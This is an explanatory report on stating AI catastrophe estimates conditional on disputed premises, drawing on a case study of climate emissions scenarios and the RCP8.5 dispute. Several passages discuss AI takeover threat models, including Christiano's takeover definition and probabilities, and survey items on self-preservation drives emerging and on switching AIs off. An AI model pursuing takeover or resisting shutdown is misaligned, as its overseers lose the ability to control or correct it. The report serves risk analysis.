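# Reporting AI risk assessments conditional on disputed background assumptions

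## What it means to report a risk conditional on a disputed premise

A conditional risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is if some background claim is true. Its author gives one figure for each answer to a disputed question, such as whether AI will take months or decades to go from human-level ability to far beyond it. Readers can then weight the figures by how likely they think each answer is. Most published estimates instead give a single overall figure that already reflects the author's view on every disputed question. Climate scientists, forecasters, grant-makers and government advisers have all had to choose between one figure and several. The choice matters a good deal for AI because informed people's overall estimates of catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain, and a single figure doesn't show why they differ.

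### One sentence from Toronto

Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm. In *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, Shivaune Field (2026) quoted his claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The article didn't include a number or a condition with the claim.

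A reader of that sentence cannot tell whether "high" means 10% or 60%. Granger Morgan's 2014 review of how analysts collect expert judgment, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, lists the inadequacy of purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty as a key issue. The sentence also leaves out what a takeover is, how fast Christiano expects AI to improve, and whether he assumes that companies and governments will carry on as they are.

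Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gave a longer account of the same lecture and supplied much of this. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower, because he hoped governments would slow development. The coin flip is therefore conditional on development continuing at full speed, and for the case where governments do slow it, he said only that the risk would remain "exceptionally high". Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reported a premise behind the claim. Christiano sees no evidence that progress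 will slow in the next four years, and thinks that AI systems which design their own successors could speed it up.

Other journalists emphasized different statements. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, led with Christiano's remark that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That remark ranks causes of death over a lifetime, so it concerns death rather than takeover and has no three-year limit. Wells's own subtitle, that AI will "probably" kill most of us, is stronger than the passages Wells quotes beneath it.

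Much the same happened a week later, when Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the figure in the headline and the condition in the body. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, attached the condition to the 10% figure and reported the coin-flip remark as a 50% chance of disaster with no time limit. Both articles are fair to Christiano, but one turned a remark about orders of magnitude into a point estimate, and their readers would come away with different ideas of what the 10% refers to.

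In 2023, Christiano published a detailed breakdown of his views about AI "doom", largely because listeners had misunderstood some figures he gave on a podcast. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for one by the still smarter systems that those AIs build. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete at 20%, of which 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war. He put the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%, which combines the 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano could therefore have truthfully given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as "the risk from AI". He also warned that his numbers change from day to day and should be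 treated as having about half a significant figure.

That breakdown is by outcome, however, so each figure still averages over different premises about how fast AI progresses, how hard the technical problems are, and how strong regulation is.

### The two kinds of estimate and the formula that joins them

A premise, in this report, is a background claim that a risk estimate depends on and that informed people disagree about. An unconditional estimate, written P(H) for a harm H, is the overall probability someone gives H after averaging over their uncertainty about the premises. A conditional estimate, written P(H | A), is the probability they give H supposing that premise A is true. Giving a conditional estimate does not commit them to any view about A. For example, someone who thinks a sudden leap in AI ability is very unlikely can still think that catastrophe would probably follow if one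 occurred.

The law of total probability connects them. List the possible answers to the disputed question as A₁, A₂ and so on, in such a way that exactly one of them is true. Then

P(H) = Σ P(H | Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the answers. The terms P(Aᵢ) are the weights, and they add up to 1. Anyone who has the conditional estimates can put in their own weights and get their own total. The reverse does not work: from P(H) alone no arithmetic recovers the parts, because endlessly many combinations give the same total.

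It must also be possible to state the premise without mentioning the harm. One reader of Christiano's 2023 post put the probability of catastrophe at 95% or more, given that AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and later explained that this condition covered any measures that turn out to be insufficient. If the premise is that safeguards prove insufficient, catastrophe follows almost by definition, and the whole dispute is then about how probable the premise is. The reader acknowledged that any change in the total came from this second, much vaguer probability.

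In an invented example, AI takeoff, the move from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, is either fast or slow. Alignment, making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, is either hard or easy. Two forecasters, Vera and Tom, agree on the risk of catastrophe in each of the four combinations but disagree about how likely the combinations are.

| Invented case | Risk, according to both | Vera's weight | Tom's weight |
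|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | 40% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fast takeoff, easy alignment | 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Slow takeoff, hard alignment | 10% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Slow takeoff, easy alignment | 1% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Unconditional estimate | | 23.1% | 6.25% |

Vera's total is 20 + 1 + 2 + 0.1 = 23.1%. Tom's is 2 + 0.75 + 3 + 0.5 = 6.25%. They agree on how dangerous advanced AI is under given circumstances, but someone who saw only the totals would think they disagreed about that. If both learned that takeoff will be fast and alignment hard, both would say 40%. If they learned only that takeoff will be fast, Vera would move to 30% and Tom to 13.75%. The gap between them would be about as many percentage points as before, because they would still disagree about alignment.

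An aggregate combines several people's estimates into one figure. The mean of Vera's and Tom's overall estimates is about 14.7%, which matches neither forecaster's view. A third person would report that figure if they agreed with Vera and Tom on the four risks and held weights halfway between theirs. A reader could not work out from 14.7% that Vera and Tom agree on every conditional estimate.

Agreement on a total can mislead just as badly. Suppose a third forecaster, Lena, puts the four risks at 60%, 18%, 30% and 6%, in the order of the table, with weights of 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35. Her total is 9 + 4.5 + 7.5 + 2.1 = 23.1%, the same as Vera's, although the two differ on every risk and every weight. If takeoff turned out to be slow, Vera's estimate would drop to 7% and Lena's only to 16%. They might well spend a safety budget differently too, since nearly all of Vera's risk comes from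 the fast-and-hard case, while Lena's is spread over three cases.

### Four kinds of premise

Premises about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are claims about the world, some of them about the future. The weight a person gives such a premise is an ordinary probability. Experiments and observation can change it, and two people who see the same evidence have some reason to move their probabilities closer together.

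Future policy choices are a different kind of premise, because some of the people who read risk estimates will help decide whether AI companies slow down or governments make them. A minister can hardly treat the chance of her own government acting as evidence about the world. She needs two conditional estimates, one with action and one without, because the difference between them is what action would achieve.

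The analyst makes the modelling choices: which outcome to count, over what period, and by what method. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two figures from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%, and the risk of what he called the existential threat at "more than 50%". The figures need not conflict, since extinction within 20 years is a narrower event than an existential threat with no date. No evidence could show which definition is right, so the analyst can only state which one they are using. Methods are a little different because some forecast better than others, and a weight on a method expresses how much the analyst trusts it.

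Some disputed premises concern values. In 2023 Christiano wrote that an AI takeover need not kill anyone and might not even be an objectively terrible future, though he thought it pretty bad in expectation. Whether a takeover that people survive counts as a catastrophe is a question of values, and philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to answers to such questions. Either way, a reader who gives a moral view a weight of 0.3 is not forecasting that something will happen three times in ten, and a total averaged over several moral views is closer to a compromise than to a prediction.

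A single short claim can depend on all of these. Christiano's coin-flip estimate rests on a belief about how fast AI can improve, a supposition that nobody slows it down, a three-year window, and a definition of takeover based on who is in control, with deaths treated separately.

### Risk if nobody acts

Estimates conditional on nobody acting to prevent the risk cause the most confusion. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, taking into account that people would do their best to prevent it. When a reader asked about a world without that effort, he gave roughly 50%, rising to something like 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. The 35-point difference between 15% and 50% roughly measures how much he expected precautions to reduce the risk. Quoting the 50% as his forecast overstates it more than threefold. It is also a mistake to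 cite the 15% as grounds for doing nothing, because that estimate depends on people acting.

Bensinger and colleagues make a similar conditional claim. They hold that if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert this. Deriving an overall probability of extinction from these two claims requires an estimate of how likely that response is. Readers who take the document as a prediction of doom implicitly assume that this likelihood is near zero.

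"Nothing is done" is also ambiguous. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products behave well, and it is unclear whether that counts as effort. Christiano's version let police forces and armies buy AI systems to enforce the law and win wars, but ruled out a wave of new laws against AI. He still called the ambiguity serious and doubted that the supposition was fully coherent. The wording had not settled by 2026. In Wells's account, the condition is development "as rapidly as possible". In Patel's interview, it is that developers move ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them. The same interview gives Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year as conditional on "the current development trajectory, if we do not slow". Developers may well be moving more slowly than they could, so figures given under these conditions are not strictly comparable.

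### The premises that divide experts

The most useful premises to condition on are those that informed people dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) starts from two extreme estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and analyzed 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

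| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
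| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |

Respondents who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that one can always switch them off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Those who believed that drives for self-preservation would emerge tended to worry about catastrophe, the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". When beliefs about two premises are correlated, a reader using the formula cannot weight the premises separately and multiply, and has to weight their combinations instead, as Vera and Tom did.

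Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the argument that AI systems with very different aims would pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. But knowing the term was only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, and people already worried about AI are more likely to have read about it. When Field gave respondents short texts on the subject, their opinions hardly changed. That fits a disagreement about premises better than a lack of familiarity with the research.

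The sample was small, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship program that supported the study. The percentages on timing are probably also out of date, because Field collected them before October 2026, when AI systems produced a surge of new mathematics. Scott reports that, in Christiano's view, this surge surpassed the previous decade. The statements are less dated as a list of what people argue about.

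Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied the reasons behind such opinions in *Why They Disagree*, using a group of language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, found 7,526 pairs that could not both be true, and looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain if the others were resolved. Causal beliefs made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and evaluations 11.1%.

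Under the four-way classification of premises above, about 85% of these roots concern how the world is, works or will go, so their weights can be treated as ordinary probabilities. In one worked example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures catching up with new threats applies when there is no second chance. Four further disagreements between them derive from the one about gradual arrival, so differing views on takeoff speed account for much of the gap between Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's zero.

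The method may undercount values. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, more than for any other type, and the models had to infer them. An earlier working-paper version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement over moral values about existential risk or jobs, whereas the later version gives a figure of 11.1%. The mix of disagreements also depends on the risk. When the topic was AI companions, guests argued more about what a good human relationship is. Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to converge as evidence comes in and causal disputes to narrow through research and testing, while definitions and values need translation or negotiation. Waiting for evidence is a problem for existential risk, because some of the forecasts resolve only when it is too late to use the answer.

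One such premise was still disputed in late November 2026. Patel (2026) hosted the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They differed mainly on how likely it is that, before 2029, AI progress will become self-reinforcing and produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

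### Whether to combine experts who hold different models

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, the climate and energy researcher David Keith (1996) argued against averaging the judgments of experts who hold different models of how a system works. If experts share a model and differ only in how they read noisy data, their errors partly cancel, and the average is better than most of the individual judgments. But when their models differ, the share of experts who favor a model is not the probability that it is correct, and the average may describe a world that none of them believes in. Keith preferred to keep the judgments separate and ask what each implies for the decision.

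Of the invented forecasters, Vera and Tom use the same model with different inputs, so their average of 14.7% is still the total for a coherent set of weights. Vera and Lena use different models but both arrive at 23.1%. An analyst who published only their average would be reporting a consensus without showing that they disagree about the reasoning behind it.

The usual reply is that a decision-maker has to weight the experts somehow, because in the end the government either builds the sea wall or doesn't. If a safety measure is worth adopting when the risk exceeds 5%, Vera and Tom both favor it, and nobody needs to weigh their estimates against each other. This is how Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree on the need for a plan. If the threshold is 10%, Vera is for the measure and Tom is against it. A minister who adopts it on their advice acts as though Vera's estimate deserves at least 22% of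 the weight, even if the minister has never thought about weights. In the climate debate, supporters of probabilities also argued that if experts decline to say how likely the possibilities are, politicians will make their own estimates to suit themselves.

This reply only partly answers Keith's objection. Someone must assign weights, but that doesn't mean the analyst should do it beforehand and out of sight, or by counting how many people hold each view. The reply does count against leaving the weights entirely to readers, since most of them know less about takeoff speed than Vera or Tom does. Experts can address both concerns by publishing their conditional estimates along with their own weights, labeled as their own. The drawback is that this shows the public how far apart the experts are. Climate scientists faced this choice on a large scale when they had to decide whether to assign probabilities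 to scenarios of future emissions.

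## Climate scenarios published without probabilities, 2000 to 2026

Since 2000, climate scientists have published four generations of emissions scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Each scenario describes a possible course of the world's emissions, and its warming estimates hold only if emissions take that course. Scientists state how likely a given amount of warming is within a scenario, but they leave readers to judge how likely each scenario is. The result is a 26-year record of how the public, the press and politicians have used conditional estimates.

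### From emissions to temperature

A research team first writes down its assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and climate policy. It enters them into an integrated assessment model, a computer model of energy and land use that calculates the resulting emissions year by year. A climate model then calculates how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap and how far temperatures would rise for those emissions. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so scientists run the climate model many times with different settings and report the spread of results.

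The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated warming under the newest set of scenarios. The set's Medium scenario assumes that governments keep their 2025 climate policies and add none. The world then emits about 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) between 2024 and 2100. Hausfather ran these emissions through 841 versions of a simple climate model, a collection that scientists had tuned to match past warming and ocean heat content. The median result was 2.9°C of warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900. Nine in ten results fell between 2.2°C and 3.9°C, and about 3% reached 4°C.

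That 3% is a conditional estimate, P(H | A), where H is warming of at least 4°C by 2100 and A is the Medium scenario. The scenario's developers give no figure for P(A), and supplying one is harder than it was for Vera and Tom, whose four cases covered every possibility. Emissions can follow endlessly many paths, so the chance that the world follows the Medium path exactly is practically zero. The reader has to treat each scenario as representing a band of similar futures and assign each band a probability. The overall probability of H then depends partly on where the reader draws the boundaries between bands.

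Some of the conditions are easy to miss. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026), which presents the newest set of scenarios, assumes in all of them that climate change has no impacts, because other researchers add the impacts afterwards. The paper acknowledges that this assumption matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. A world 3°C hotter might not be able to sustain the economic activity that produces its emissions.

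Modelers also choose which quantities to assume and which to calculate. In earlier rounds, they fixed the amount of CO2 in the air, which left out uncertainty about how much of the gas oceans and forests absorb. The new scenarios are for CMIP7, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups around the world run their climate models on common inputs. Most CMIP7 runs will fix emissions and use the climate models to calculate the concentration. The range of warming within a scenario may well widen because it will include the uncertainty about absorption, even though scientists are no less certain than before.

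### Four generations of scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Researchers had produced them with six models, and the report grouped them into four storylines. These differ in whether the world becomes more globalized or more regional, and in whether it puts economic growth or social and environmental goals first. In the A1 storyline, for example, the world is globalized and focused on markets, incomes grow fast, population grows slowly and technology develops quickly. One A1 variant, A1FI, relies heavily on fossil fuels. In A2, trade barriers between regions slow innovation. None of the 40 scenarios included climate policy, and the IPCC declined to call any of them the most likely or the central one.

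The next set, from 2011, consisted of four representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100, and RCP8.5 was the highest. The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) followed in 2015–17 and paired five storylines with such energy levels. SSP5-8.5, for instance, paired the storyline "fossil-fuelled development" with the level of RCP8.5. The CMIP7 scenarios of 2026 have names that describe their emissions, such as High and Medium.

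| Set | IPCC assessments that used it | Highest scenario | Warming in 2100: median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES, 2000 | 2001, 2007 | A1FI | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1°C) |
| RCPs, 2011 | 2013 | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5°C) |
| SSPs, 2015–17 | 2021 | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| CMIP7, 2026 | The next one | High | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |

Hausfather ran all four high-end scenarios through the same climate model, so the differences in the last column come from the emissions, not from changes in the modelled physics. The top of the range barely moved for two decades, which may have made the high end look like a finding even though it was an assumption that successive teams had chosen to keep.

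### The 2001 dispute in *Nature*

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to the missing probabilities almost at once. The IPCC had just projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100, a range that combined uncertainty about emissions and the climate, without giving a likelihood for any part of it. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), Schneider took 3.5°C as an example of a dangerous threshold. The chance of passing it was 23% with one selection of scenarios and climate sensitivities and 39% with another. Anyone using the scenarios to assess risk would have to make such a selection, and Schneider thought the experts were better placed to make it than their readers. One reason, as the IPCC (2007) later summarized it, is that experts have established techniques for controlling bias in such judgments.

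Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied for the SRES team that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Emissions depend on social systems, which they considered fundamentally different from natural systems. They also thought research into the harm from climate change should go ahead regardless of how likely that harm is. A related objection is that when experts are ignorant, giving subjective probabilities hides their ignorance. Schneider answered that scientists also often have to estimate probabilities for natural systems they cannot measure.

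Two weeks after that reply appeared, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C for warming by 2100. The SRES scenarios had no weights, so they counted 35 of them as equally likely, as Schneider had predicted users would. The IPCC noted in 2007 that such results are only as realistic as their assumptions, and it listed the equal weighting among the key ones.

Giving every scenario equal weight favors the families for which teams happened to write more scenarios, so it is not neutral. The A1 family accounted for 17 of the 40 SRES scenarios and the A2 family for six. Equal weights therefore make an A1 world almost three times as likely as an A2 world, which no one had argued. Weighting the four families equally instead would give a different range of warming from the same physics.

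Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell took Schneider's side in a letter to *Nature* that September, *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change*. In *Managing Climate Change Risks*, Jones (2003) then developed a method that relies less on the probabilities. The analyst starts from the harm, for example the point at which corals on the Great Barrier Reef bleach or an Australian catchment runs short of water, and asks how likely the climate is to pass that point under various assumptions. A conclusion is robust if it holds under very different starting weights. One of Jones's robust conclusions was that cutting emissions removes the highest temperatures first, so the first cuts avoid the most damage. People can accept this conclusion even if they disagree completely about which scenario is most likely.

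The strength of Grubler and Nakicenovic's argument depends on the reader. A government choosing its energy policy, like the minister in the previous section, has little use for a probability that it will choose well. An engineer deciding how large to build a reservoir has no say in what China or the United States burns, so for her their policies are uncertain facts, much like future rainfall. Climate scientists were writing for both readers, but scenarios without probabilities suit the government better than the engineer.

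### Probabilities inside each storyline

van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, tried a middle course. They kept the SRES storylines as premises without weights and put probabilities on the details within each one. Brian O'Neill had already done this for population forecasts. His reasoning was that people can judge how likely a trend is within a particular kind of world more meaningfully than they can judge how likely that world is. Economic growth over a century, for instance, depends on whether globalization continues, and it is hard to give odds on that. But if one supposes that globalization proceeds rapidly, the plausible growth rates fall within a narrower band.

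The team first identified the most important uncertain inputs to its energy model, using an earlier study that included a two-day expert workshop. For each storyline, it gave each of these inputs a probability distribution that fitted the story. It then drew values at random from the distributions for 750 model runs and recorded how much emissions varied and which inputs were responsible. Total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon across the storylines, or roughly 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of CO2. Both the differences between storylines and the distributions within them contributed to this range. Income growth, population growth, energy demand, oil resources and fuel preferences were among the inputs that mattered most.

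This method also deals with a weakness of fully probabilistic models. A model that draws each input separately can produce combinations that make little sense together, such as a rapid rise in incomes alongside very slow technological change. A storyline avoids this by linking the inputs, much as Vera and Tom linked their premises by weighting them in combination.

The distributions still rested on expert judgment and what van Vuuren and colleagues called "educated guesswork", though they pointed out that every method of projecting a century ahead involves some guesswork. Readers had to weight the storylines themselves or do without a combined estimate. The range of 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes was also conditional on governments adopting no climate policy, an assumption that later became outdated.

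### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 describes a world in which coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100. It was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so it was the only one that showed what could happen if governments did nothing. Other no-policy scenarios in the research literature had much lower emissions. The modelers who built RCP8.5 had described it in 2011 as a relatively conservative "business as usual" case. It was also convenient for climate research, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. Many scientists compared RCP8.5 with a low-emissions pathway and called the difference the benefit of climate policy, and journalists reported the RCP8.5 results as predictions.

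In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and the climate policy researcher Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that scientists and the media should stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. Policies already in place pointed to about 3°C of warming. They worried that exaggerating the likely course would make the problem look beyond control. They labeled the main scenarios with verbal likelihoods from "likely" to "highly unlikely", which was part of what Schneider had asked for.

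Hausfather has since estimated how much of the apparent improvement in outlook came from correcting this mistake. Projected warming is about 1.7°C lower under current policies than under SSP5-8.5. He attributes about 0.7°C of the difference to real progress in cutting emissions and the remaining 1°C, more than half, to the old baseline never having been particularly likely.

### The seven scenarios of 2026

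ScenarioMIP, the project that designs the common scenarios for climate models, dropped the high end of the old range in a paper that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026. The paper called the emissions level of SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. It also raised the bottom of the range, because emissions had not fallen after 2020 as they do in the lowest earlier scenarios. The seven replacement scenarios appear below with Hausfather's estimates of the warming they would cause.

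| Scenario | What it supposes | Warming in 2100: median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then a rapid fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0°C) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3°C) |
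| Low | Emissions low enough that warming probably stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7°C) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming goes well past 1.5°C, then large-scale removal of greenhouse gases brings it back | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5°C) |
| Very Low | Warming returns to about 1.5°C by 2100 after passing it by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5°C) |

Median temperatures differ by 1.7°C between the lowest and highest scenarios, and the range within the Medium scenario alone is just as wide. So even if future emissions were known exactly, the temperature would still be very uncertain.

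The developers again gave no probabilities. They acknowledged that several recent studies had produced probabilistic emissions projections, but said these depend on subjective judgments that much of the field doesn't share, and left the question to later research. Yet they defined a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", so calling SSP5-8.5 implausible effectively gives it a probability close to zero. They designed the High and Very Low scenarios to mark the upper and lower limits of what is plausible, and expect people to judge both less likely than the scenarios in between. They also warned against reading Medium as the most likely course. Readers can therefore rank the scenarios roughly but can't use that ranking in calculations.

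The set has no scenario without climate policy, so it gives readers no reason to call any of its scenarios "business as usual", as RCP8.5 came to be called. High assumes that governments reverse existing policies, and its developers describe it, in a passage that Pielke quotes, as a "deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends". Medium is now the most likely to be misused, because "current policies" sounds even more like a forecast than "business as usual" did.

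### The president's post

On May 16, 2026, President Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media and claimed that the UN's top climate committee (the IPCC) had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Several right-leaning news outlets repeated the claim. Three days later, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explained in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the IPCC doesn't develop, control or own climate scenarios and had published nothing that called one wrong. The IPCC did publish the SRES scenarios in its own name in 2000, but research groups have organized the later sets. The article also reported that the world is still on course for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming.

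Trump's claim is also illogical. "If coal use grows fivefold, the world will probably warm by between 4°C and 5°C" doesn't become false when coal use stops growing. The developers had changed their view of the premise, which doesn't affect the estimate conditional on it. But only people who had presented RCP8.5 as a supposition can fully use this defense, because anyone who had called it business as usual had made a poor forecast.

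A White House executive order on scientific standards had already used the valid part of this criticism in May 2025, when it listed the government's past use of RCP8.5 among misleading uses of science. Hausfather and Peters had made a similar complaint in 2020, but as climate scientists correcting their own field. By 2026 the president was presenting it as evidence that climate science itself was bogus.

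### Pielke against Hausfather

The argument about language continued on September 22, when Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* about a new round of "forecasts" from climate scientists. They put the odds of a world 3°C warmer under today's policies at about even by 2100 and three in four by 2150. They also gave current policies a 25% chance of leading to more than 4°C by 2150, and wrote that worst-case warming "remains very much on the table".

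In *Fool Us Once*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2026) accused them of smuggling RCP8.5 back in. He objected that the IPCC produces projections conditional on scenarios, never forecasts, and that the figures came from Hausfather's own calculations because results from the full climate models were not yet available. He also objected that the scenarios' developers had modeled policies and economies only as far as 2100. To study slow processes in oceans and ice sheets, the developers used simple rules to extend the emissions curves beyond that year, and they said that the extensions don't come from the models of energy and the economy. In the Medium scenario, the extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2100 and 2150. In the High scenario, it brings total emissions by 2150 to almost exactly the total that RCP8.5 had reached by 2100.

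Pielke is right on both points. The 25% figure is conditional on 2025 policies continuing for 75 years and then on a stylized curve for another 50. Few newspaper readers would have realized that the second condition applied. Hausfather had written in his own explainer that there is no reason to expect policies to stay as they are.

Pielke also asked how the consequences of RCP8.5 could remain possible once scientists had retired the scenario. They can, because different scenarios can lead to the same outcome. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, the High scenario produces 4.4°C of warming in 2100, close to the old median for SSP5-8.5. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the consortium of emissions-modelling teams, states that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* adds that the lower ceiling doesn't mean the world has avoided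 severe consequences.

Neither man says how likely the High scenario is. Hausfather puts the chance of more than 4°C by 2150 at about 25% under Medium and about 60% under High. Someone who considers only these two scenarios would put the overall chance at 28.5% if they gave High a weight of 10%, and at 42.5% if they gave it a weight of 50%. If both sides stated a weight, much of their dispute over what is "on the table" would become a dispute about that weight.

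### What went wrong with RCP8.5

Reporting the projections conditionally worked well. Scientists could abandon the emissions premise in 2026 without changing the physics, and anyone who had stated the condition had nothing to retract. A single all-things-considered forecast from 2011 would have combined the premise with the physics, and critics could have blamed the climate models for a mistake about coal use. The choice of premises was weaker. Only one of the four RCPs was a no-policy pathway, so even a careful reader could not tell how extreme it was compared with other no-policy futures.

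The missing probabilities caused more of the harm. Its developers had given RCP8.5 no probability, and the phrase "business as usual" implied one. A stated probability of, say, 10% would have made the phrase hard to defend. Experts might well have chosen a number that was far too high, because in 2011 coal use was climbing and solar power was expensive. But others could have challenged a published number and lowered it as solar prices fell. The unstated assumption spread through thousands of papers and took much longer to correct.

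Careless quotation was the immediate cause of the error, but better journalism alone would not have prevented it, because scientists used the phrase before newspapers did. Weights alone would not be enough either, since the 2026 op-ed named today's policies as the condition and still called the results forecasts.

Researchers at the French business school EDHEC proposed in 2025 that analysts attach approximate probabilities to climate scenarios. Investors are in much the same position as the reservoir engineer, because the price they put on a coastal property or a coal mine already implies some view of which future is likely. The ScenarioMIP developers' objection that the field doesn't share the necessary judgments is a reason not to publish a single official set of probabilities. It is a weaker reason not to publish several sets, each under the names of the people whose judgments it reflects.

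### A tested model between premise and outcome

Climate scientists could leave out the probabilities and still give readers reliable information, because they had a tested model linking emissions to warming. Hausfather's 841 model versions all had to reproduce the warming and ocean heat that scientists have already measured. Experts who disagree completely about future coal use can accept the same range of warming for a given path of emissions. They also agree on measuring warming by the average temperature at the Earth's surface.

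AI risk has no equivalent model with a record of successful predictions, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe given a fast takeoff and hard alignment is itself an expert's opinion. In the study of Lex Fridman's podcast guests, causal beliefs were the most common source of disagreement about existential risk, whereas the main causal link in climate science is its best-tested part. Like Vera and Lena, many AI experts disagree about the risk in each scenario as well as each scenario's probability. If they publish scenarios without probabilities, as some AI reports do, readers don't get reliable estimates of the risk in each scenario.

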